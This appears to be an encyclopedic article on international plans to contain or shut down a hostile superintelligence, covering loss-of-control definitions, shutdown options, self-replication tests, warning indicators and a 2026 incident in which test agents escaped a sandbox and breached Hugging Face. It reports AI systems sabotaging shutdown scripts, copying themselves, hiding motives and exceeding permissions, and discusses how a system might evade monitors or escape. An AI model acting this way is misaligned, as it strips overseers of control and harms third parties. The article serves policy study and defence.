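# International Response Plans for a Hostile Superintelligence: Shutdown, Containment and Exercises

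## What kind of emergency the plans are meant for

In an international response plan for a hostile superintelligence, governments, armed forces and companies arrange in advance how they would stop an AI system that has escaped human control and works against people. A superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rogue AI is one that nobody controls, including its developers and users. A system directed by a criminal or a foreign army is not rogue in this sense, because police or diplomats can deal with whoever is in charge of it. A hostile superintelligence is a superintelligent rogue AI that works against human efforts to stop it. No such system exists, but in 2026 several smaller incidents involved real AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, and journalists often call those systems "rogue" in a looser sense.

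### Loss of control, costly or final

The emergency is usually called loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead said there was "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the earlier wording. The change matters for planning because a government can prepare for an extremely costly recovery, but it is hard to see how it would plan for a situation with no clear way to recover.

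There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that some require a system more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. One US Senate bill includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which would cover much ordinary faulty software. They worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. They therefore placed twelve scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence, and identified three degrees of loss of control: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded", which people can contain at great cost; and "strict", which is permanent and ends in human extinction. The scales are arbitrary and use economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence,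 so they offer a way to sort scenarios, not to measure them.

"Bounded" corresponds roughly to "extremely costly". "Strict" is narrower than "impossible", because people could lose control for good and still be alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes this point and bases its planning framework on the difference between extremely costly and impossible recovery. Where recovery is extremely costly, responders work in a fixed order. They first contain the rogue AI, which stops it from spreading or acting. They then neutralise it, removing the contained system so that services can safely return, and finally recover services and institutions. Where recovery is impossible, there is no response to plan. All the useful work must be done beforehand, by closing off the routes to that position, so that a case that would have been impossible to recover from becomes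 an extremely costly one. Gruetzemacher's examples are hardware that demands cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous machine can act, and physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure that stay in human hands.

The distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable emergencies is a good guide to spending money in advance, but it seems much less useful during an emergency. Whether recovery is possible depends on how capable the system is and how far it has spread, and a capable adversary would have good reason to hide both. A government would probably have to begin its response without knowing whether recovery was possible.

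### An adversary or an accident

In adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people who oversee it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case as a plausible scenario, not as a forecast. A company under competitive pressure hands much of its AI research to its newest model, which speeds that research up about tenfold. The model gets better at deception, finding software flaws and winning the staff's trust. The company's safety teams fear that it may soon be able to break out of the secure research space and copy itself to a remote data centre. They also believe they could not tell if it were planning this.

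Accidental loss of control doesn't require any system to have such a plan. In Gruetzemacher's example, many AI agents (systems that pursue goals by using tools such as a web browser) compete for the same resources so fast that they drain an energy supply or a financial market before any human can step in. He also counts slow dependence as accidental, where a society relies on AI for so long that it loses the skills to do without it or can no longer agree to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and mostly set it aside.

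The two kinds of emergency call for different tools. An accident ends once someone disconnects the systems from each other, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are measures set up in advance that act automatically and reset quickly, like the rule that halts US stock trading during a steep fall. An adversary adapts to whatever people do, so for that case he recommends an escalation ladder, a planned series of increasingly severe measures. Each needs higher authority than the last and stays in force until responders have verified that it worked. But the two kinds may look alike at first. Gruetzemacher describes deeply embedded AI systems whose joint behaviour resembles an attack although no system intended one. An emergency may also be hard to notice as it begins. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* predicts that control will slip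 gradually and then suddenly, rather than in an overnight takeover with a dramatic blackout.

A hostile superintelligence is the most extreme adversarial case. According to Bengio and colleagues, three conditions would have to hold together for an AI system to undermine human control. The system must have sufficient capabilities, such as the ability to evade oversight and carry out long plans. It must be inclined to use them to undermine control. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

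Somebody could build in the propensity deliberately, but the more common concern is misalignment, meaning that a system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach the location instead of the coin. Experts dispute whether errors of this kind could grow into resistance to shutdown. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

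### No single plug to pull

An AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and a trained model is stored as a large file of them. To produce the file for a leading model, a company runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training did.

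A model's weights are stored in a file, which does nothing until it is loaded into the memory of working chips and run by software that feeds it inputs and carries out the results. A popular service runs many copies at once, often in several data centres. Switching off one row of machines therefore stops only some of the model's activity, and even switching off all of them doesn't delete the file.

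Who can stop a model depends on who holds its weights. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and users reach the model over the internet. The company can refuse requests, change the model for everyone or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, people will before long be able to run near equivalents of today's closed models on private machines, where the company cannot switch them off.

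Closed weights can also get out. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A rogue AI that copied its own weights to outside servers would create much the same problem as a thief. In at least one laboratory study, a model did this when it had the chance, using files that the researchers had presented as its weights.

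This is why there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that a US "kill switch" bill of July 2026 would require companies to keep the ability to disable their own models, but would not create a central button either.

Shutdown can mean at least four things. Stopping the model service reaches only the copies that the provider hosts. Stopping the compute by closing a data centre halts every model in the building, whoever operates it, along with the building's other work. Shutting down the network cuts copies off from one another and from their targets but leaves them running. Cutting the power stops nearly everything without a generator or a battery, including the water supply. Gruetzemacher adds that a rogue AI would also need robots and factories to function worldwide,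 and warns that responders may not know which machines matter. They might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, and most of the fear of collateral damage comes from that possibility.

### Response, prevention and pause

A response plan takes effect once people have lost control. Alignment research, testing before release and tight security come earlier and are meant to make the plan unnecessary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison from fire safety, in which building codes keep fires from starting and fire escapes limit the losses when one starts anyway. The paper itself is about prevention, which corresponds to the building codes. A response plan corresponds to the fire escape, which also has to be installed before a fire. Chinese emergency law accordingly treats prevention, preparedness,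 early warning, rescue and reconstruction as one cycle.

A negotiated pause is a separate measure, in which developers or states agree to stop or slow the building of more capable systems so that a dangerous one is not built, at least for a while. A country can also try this alone. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill of September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Such a ban would remove the need for an emergency response if it held everywhere, but by itself it would not specify what to switch off if a laboratory in another country ignored it.

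Gruetzemacher thinks that hardening infrastructure is politically tractable in a way that a pause is not. This may well be right for hardening and for circuit breakers, which resemble safety devices that stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have. But he concedes that preparing an escalation ladder is politically difficult and requires authority at the level of national security. The ladder is the part meant for an adversary, so the argument that response plans are politically easier is weakest for a hostile superintelligence.

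### From thought experiment to government business

Samuel Butler wrote about this worry in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener discussed it in the twentieth century. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* reported that experts broadly agreed known systems still posed no significant risk of this kind because their capabilities were too limited.

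Response planning for AI emergencies is recent. In July 2024 Wasil and colleagues treated loss of control of AI as a problem for emergency planners, alongside terrorism and pandemics. They noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks, and called for written plans, agreed triggers for activating them and regular drills. That September an international group of experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems.

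Western rules followed in 2025, with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July, a California law in September and a New York law in December. All three cover loss of control, and under them companies are to assess the danger and report serious incidents. How a government should respond to such a report was a separate and rather neglected question. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that governments had no common framework for responding and that nobody had set clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. In October 2025, another RAND team's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a "robot insurgency".

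In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still could not bring about a loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Part of that judgement was soon out of date. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' bill* noted that AI models had by then been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. The breach falls well short of the 2026 definition of loss of control, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. But it prompted developers to join the planning, and by October OpenAI, Anthropic and others were working through scenarios in which a rogue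 AI damages banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

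## Whether any response could work in time

The case for writing a response plan rests on four premises:

1. An emergency with a hostile AI system is likely enough to matter.
2. There would be a period in which people could still act.
3. Responders who had prepared would do better than responders who improvised.
4. Planning would not itself add more risk than it removes.

Someone can accept all four without believing a plan would beat every possible superintelligence. Each of the four has serious critics, though, and anyone who rejects even one has a reason to put the effort elsewhere.

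### How likely an emergency is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026) reports both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but is unpersuaded, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

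Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and planners need a different one, the chance of an emergency that people can still stop. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that wiping out humanity "wouldn't be that easy". If that is right, more of the possible attacks would leave people alive and able to respond, which strengthens the case for planning.

Stix and colleagues think it very likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat, though they give no numerical estimate. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push society into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Their argument is of little help in deciding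 how much to spend on preparation, since an event that is nearly certain within two centuries may still be improbable within ten years. But even a small chance of a very large loss is enough to justify some planning.

Other critics object to describing AI as rogue. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans, not AI agents, go rogue. Desai doesn't dispute that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and government sites, Anthropic's Claude hacked four companies and Google's Gemini hacked three. But in Desai's view, the agents tried every available route to a fixed goal, as software does when nobody specifies its limits, and calling them rogue makes the developers look helpless when they were not. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise calls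 the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* argues that the danger comes from AI that does exactly what people ask.

Developers might help by specifying more limits, but nobody can predict every route a capable agent will find to its goal. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an agent that was supposed to book gym sessions for its user. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce its own restrictions, so it booked further ahead than the gym allowed. When the user asked to move up a waitlist, it cancelled a stranger's reservation.

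Whether an agent rebelled or obeyed too literally matters little to a responder who has to stop it. Mouzouni (2026), in *The "Rogue AI" Fallacy*, also thinks that agents obey too well, yet reports that OpenAI's agent took more than 17,000 recorded steps over one weekend in the Hugging Face breach without anyone approving them one by one. Desai's point does bear on how hard the agent would be to stop. An agent whose only goal is to get the answers to a test wouldn't be hostile to the people switching it off, but a capable enough one might resist simply because it can't get the answers once it is off.

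### What tests of self-copying have found

A system that exists in one place is much easier to stop than one that can copy itself, so evaluators have tested AI systems for self-replication. Their results conflicted in early 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged that their models posed a minimal risk of self-replication, but Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that the systems they tested could copy themselves without human help.

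The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built RepliBench to test separately the skills that a system would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The tests use simulated payment processors and cloud providers. According to UK AISI, a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine the skills.

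In May 2026 Palisade Research, a US research group, published a test in which AI agents broke into other computers on an isolated network, installed a working copy of a model there and, in some runs, had the copy repeat the process. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. A much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, also reached 33% while running on a single data-centre chip. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate of Anthropic's models had been about 5% a year earlier, with Claude Opus 4.

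The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen instead, which demonstrated that they could copy a model but not that they could escape. The researchers instructed them to do it, so the test did not show whether a model would try unprompted. The researchers also planted weaknesses in the target machines. One expert told Futurism for *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades and that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this with language models outside a laboratory. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents.

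Even so, the rate rose from 5% to 81% in about a year, and the rates for newer models are probably higher. Much less is known about whether copies could keep themselves running for weeks while the owners of the machines were looking for them.

### Whether a superintelligence would leave any time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that people would not have time to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they write that once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, "humanity has essentially already lost". Their companion piece *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that a smarter-than-human system would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. Its developers might not notice that it could escape until it was already running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies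 on stolen computers. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't trust developers to act on what they do notice, because companies that caught models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each case.

They also expect little useful warning from weaker systems. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be only a narrow range of capability in which a system alarms everyone and can still be stopped.

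*Option control*, an essay on how to deny AI systems any route to a takeover, examines the related hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. If this is true, people would have to rely on an AI defender as powerful as the attacker, and the plan would be no more reliable than their reasons for trusting the defender.

In the most developed reply, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND hypothesise that even a superintelligence must operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build defences on those limits. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As the example gives AIvan greater abilities, up to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add layers of defence. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment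 against stray signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

The one-time pad is an example of such a limit. Alice combines each bit of the message *m* with one bit of the key *k* to get the ciphertext *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. For every other message *m′* of the same length there is a key, *k′* = *c* ⊕ *m′*, that would have produced the same ciphertext, and all keys are equally likely. The ciphertext therefore contains no information about the message except its length, so greater intelligence wouldn't help AIvan read it.

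AIvan could still target Alice and Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had a 50% chance of persuading each of five key-holders and needed all five, it would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). That holds only if the key-holders decide independently, and an argument or threat that works on one may well work on the rest. Offline storage is also a weaker barrier than it sounds. Stuxnet, a worm written by humans, got into isolated Iranian nuclear equipment.

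RAND argues that good defences make an attack slower and harder, raise the chance of detection and give the defenders time to respond, but it does not claim that people would win. The argument seems right for a few narrow tasks, such as proving that a shutdown order is genuine. Protecting a whole economy is much harder, and the defences have to be in place beforehand. The RAND argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but it does make "essentially already lost" look too strong as a general rule.

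Their view also assumes that a hostile system would wait until it was ready to act. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system may take significant risks if it knows its developers will soon replace it, which could mean acting before it is ready. Not every dangerous AI system would be a superintelligence, either.

### Four kinds of escaped system

Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial cases into a two-by-two matrix by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure, which he calls entrenchment.

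| Case | Capability | Entrenchment | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance system | Low | Low | Resists shutdown and could do real harm, but lacks the skill or access to be hard to contain |
| Recently escaped system | High | Low | Operates independently but still depends on chips and networks that people can identify |
| Swarm of weaker copies | Low to moderate | High | Many simple agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices, which copy themselves and adapt to avoid removal |
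| Entrenched adversary | High | High | Resists control, prepares for countermeasures and may hold money or physical assets |

A response to a nuisance system is clearly plausible, and the Hugging Face breach seems to involve such a system. The system's developer can usually end the incident alone, so an international plan adds little beyond making sure that someone reports it.

Planning probably matters most for a recently escaped system, which is dangerous enough to justify drastic action but still depends on machines that somebody could switch off. Gruetzemacher calls this case the self-exfiltration window and stresses how short it is. He also expects few incidents to involve just two or three data centres. Once a system is outside one facility, it is likely to be in many, so there may be no option between a single phone call and measures across whole countries.

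Responders could probably limit the damage from a swarm but not find every copy. People already live with computer viruses in roughly this way, although viruses don't devise new ways of evading removal. Winning against a swarm is also hard to define, since a few surviving copies may be tolerable or may start the next outbreak.

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an adversary that is already entrenched, and for a superintelligence their pessimism seems close to correct. If the system is capable but not superintelligent, people might still stop it by cutting networks or power, though doing so would cause terrible harm. Defenders of response planning should rely not on this case but on the argument that a system has to become entrenched first, and that people may be able to interrupt it while it does.

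### What a delay costs

A simple calculation shows how quickly the position could change. Suppose that ten copies of a system are running outside anyone's control and that their number doubles every 12 hours. After *t* hours there are

*N*(*t*) = 10 × 2^(*t*/12)

copies. Five days are 120 hours, or ten doublings, so the ten copies become 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. Each day of delay multiplies the number by four.

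But copies need somewhere to run. Even the small Qwen model took up a data-centre chip, and a leading model needs several. If each copy required a server with eight such chips, 10,240 copies would occupy 81,920 chips, and many of the owners would notice. Suppose instead that the system can find and take over only enough hardware for *K* = 2,000 copies, and that growth slows as free machines run out. The standard formula for limited growth is then

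*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K*/10 − 1) × 2^(−*t*/12)).

| Time since escape | Copies, unlimited hardware | Copies, hardware for 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 39 |
| 2 days | 160 | 149 |
| 3 days | 640 | 487 |
| 5 days | 10,240 | 1,675 |
| 7 days | 163,840 | 1,976 |

Every input here is an assumption, including the limit of 2,000, and nobody has measured a doubling time outside a laboratory, so the pattern is more informative than the totals. Hardware scarcity makes almost no difference for the first two days, so the value of acting early doesn't depend on how much hardware the system could eventually reach. After five days scarcity makes an enormous difference, because a late response then faces a problem of limited size instead of one that keeps doubling.

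The assumed speed of copying matters as much as the upper limit. If suitable machines are so hard to find that the copies double only every 24 hours, there are just 320 after five days, even without a limit. Governments would therefore gain time if they could make such machines harder to take over, even if they detected nothing sooner.

A shortage of chips limits how many copies can run, but it doesn't limit the stored weights from which new copies could start. Even if responders removed 99% of 10,240 copies, the remaining 102 would restore the original number in a little over three days if they kept doubling every 12 hours.

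Human procedures are slow compared with the Hugging Face breach, whose 17,000 steps average about six a minute over 48 hours. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A plan that begins by arranging a meeting would be useless in those cases, and only measures authorised in advance could work.

### Whether preparation beats improvisation

No one has ever responded to a hostile superintelligence, so the evidence that preparation helps is indirect. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a US president's agenda. These cases show that leaders get surprised, but not that a plan would have helped them.

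*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) finds that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. It concludes that planning before a crisis is essential, because unilateral action at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient. This follows only in part, since preparation doesn't make the tools themselves more effective. It can affect whether governments use them early, while they might be enough, and whether they use them together. Rival powers would have to agree on a joint procedure beforehand, because they can't negotiate one during a five-day emergency.

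Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe in a last-minute rescue, but they partly support the case for preparation. They think people will learn nothing from a smaller AI disaster unless someone has prepared to use it. They cite COVID as an example. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about lax laboratories, and many people thought a leak might have caused the pandemic. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares found that research making viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025.

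Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the invasion of Iraq. Some US officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government before September 11, and they used the attacks as an opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. The example does show, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, that people who are ready beforehand can get drastic action out of a crisis, but the action was aimed at the wrong target. If the cause of an AI emergency were unclear, officials could easily make the same mistake by using whichever plan they already had.

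### Whether a plan could do harm

One objection to writing a plan is that the adversary could read it. Developers may train later models on a published plan, and a secret one will probably be stored on a networked computer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to know its own weaknesses, and ours, better than we do. Gruetzemacher expects an entrenched adversary to prepare for containment measures. It might place copies of itself in places the plan doesn't cover, or impersonate the officials whose orders everyone must follow under the plan.

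This would defeat a plan that depended on surprise, but good security doesn't depend on it. An AI that knows exactly how a one-time pad works still can't read the message without the key, so only the key has to be secret. Planners can likewise publish who has authority and what they are prepared to switch off, while keeping authentication keys and the details of particular sites on paper or on isolated machines. They can leave some choices open until the response begins, so that there is nothing to read beforehand. A superintelligence might guess most of the rest of the plan anyway, in which case secrecy would have achieved little and kept allies from coordinating.

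Gruetzemacher goes further and thinks that an adversary should know about the plan. A system considering a takeover may hold back if it expects people to carry out drastic measures, because it would be less sure of succeeding. The threat has to be credible, and governments will hesitate to cut off their own power supply unless they have made sure their populations can survive the outage.

Deterrence, however, is at best a side benefit of plans that would be worth having without it. It works on a system that can wait, but a system facing replacement, which is Gruetzemacher's own example, has little to lose by acting. A system deterred from acting openly may also hide for longer, which moves it towards the entrenched case.

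A plan could also create false confidence. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how work to make AI safer can backfire, warns that people who believe the risk is low may skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. It also describes a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit, because others bear part of the risk. The paper is about alignment, but similar reasoning applies to response plans, since a ministry with a shutdown plan may approve a system it would otherwise have refused.

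The size of this effect is unknown. It would be worst if officials believed that the plan covered everything, so its writers should say plainly that they don't expect it to stop an entrenched superintelligence. The plan could also do harm if a false alarm led to a needless shutdown or if a government abused its emergency powers.

Planning for action abroad also risks making rivals suspicious, because preparing to disable foreign data centres in an emergency looks much like preparing to sabotage a competitor. Some strategists have openly proposed such sabotage to deter any state from seeking AI dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat isn't credible, because neither of the leading rivals could carry it out without nuclear weapons. A response plan that rivals write together, with agreed limits on what each may do, raises less suspicion than one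 that a single country writes in secret.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather put the effort into prevention. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they call for an international ban on frontier AI, with monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a state that refuses to stop. They cite the eighty years in which countries have managed nuclear weapons without a large-scale nuclear war. A response plan could do more harm than good if it drew governments away from a ban they would otherwise have adopted. But a ban and a response plan would require much of the same preparation. To enforce a ban, governments would need to know where the large collections of chips are, who can switch them off and how to reach the other governments involved at short notice. They would need the same information on the first day of an emergency.

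## Recognising the emergency and choosing how strongly to respond

On the first day, officials would have to decide whether the alarm was real, what had set it off and how much damage they were willing to do to stop the system. Their information would probably be poor, and waiting for better would give the system time to spread. A response plan divides the work into stages so that people can agree beforehand what each stage requires.

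### The stages of a plan

Gruetzemacher's stages closely match those in a guide to ordinary computer break-ins from NIST, the US standards agency. With preparation included, there are six. Containment, neutralisation and recovery come last, after these three:

1. Preparation: planners limit what AI systems can reach, assign responsibilities and agree on triggers.
2. Detection: a person or a monitoring tool notices something suspicious.
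3. Verification: responders find out whether the alarm is real, and whether they face an accident, a human attacker or a rogue AI.

None of the main published frameworks covers all six in depth. Stix and colleagues concentrate on preparation. They think too little is known about which capabilities and inclinations lead to a loss of control, so they would limit three things outside the model: its deployment setting, the resources it can reach, and its permission to use them. For instance, a hospital whose agent summarises patient records could deny it an internet connection and the right to change records. They also want reviewers to consider every action that a resource makes possible. This is hard to do, as OpenAI found when its agents turned an internal store of software packages into a message board.

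Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little outside checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can run and modify open-weight models where nobody is watching. Their recommendations include mandatory incident reports, compute tracking, whistleblower protection, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

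The substantive part of Gruetzemacher's framework begins at containment. He leaves out detection and verification, and thinks a response should still work if both go badly. This is plausible for measures that cause little disruption, which officials can take on suspicion alone. It is much harder to accept for cutting off a country's power, because he requires verification with extremely high confidence for that step and concedes that responders may not get it quickly.

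Someone must also be responsible for acting. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety engineering methods to a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found nobody in the documents with the authority to pause or restrict a model, or with responsibility for reporting incidents. They did find someone who could expand a model's use before an audit. Companies may well have filled the missing roles internally, but a government with only the public documents wouldn't know whom to contact.

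### Warning signs

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that US intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is a development that analysts decide to watch for. An indication is evidence that it is actually happening. The report proposes seven indicators:

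- scheming, in which a system pursues hidden goals while appearing obedient
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's own operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that learned to reach the coin's usual spot instead of the coin
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use

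Palisade Research, which later ran the self-copying test, found one indication of self-preservation. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of tasks and a script that would shut down the model's working environment partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, some models still sabotaged the script, though less often.

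By February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found signs of all seven indicators, so the appearance of an indicator can't be enough to declare an emergency. They instead propose a scale from Level 0, with no signs anywhere, to Level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and large-scale harm is occurring. At Level 1 the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several products. The criteria for Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

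They take no position on which level the world has reached, but they warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used and people may be too slow to contain them. The scale therefore seems more useful for deciding when to prepare than when to act.

Governments can't rely on outside monitoring to detect a loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of what analysts can learn from public information, finds that such information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that no single institution has all the kinds of expertise detection requires. For now, early warning depends mostly on what companies notice in their own systems and whether they understand it.

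### The Hugging Face breach as a test of detection

In July 2026 two companies had to recognise a real emergency and choose how strongly to respond. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the test environment had no direct internet access. Agents running on the two models still escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

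| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and others going online without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the software store, and they take it offline. |
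| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems. |
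| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI's staff or tools picked up signs of trouble three times before the breach, the first time more than six weeks earlier. Detection worked at least partly, and the failure was mostly in verification, because nobody put the signs together. The on-call staff found the right cause in June but didn't think it serious enough to stop the test. In July responders repaired the software store and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

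Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of those alerts exposed the intrusion. Its staff then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from the log of the attacker's actions, which took hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Governments and infrastructure operators should probably have such a model ready too, since they may not be able to wait for a provider to lift a restriction.

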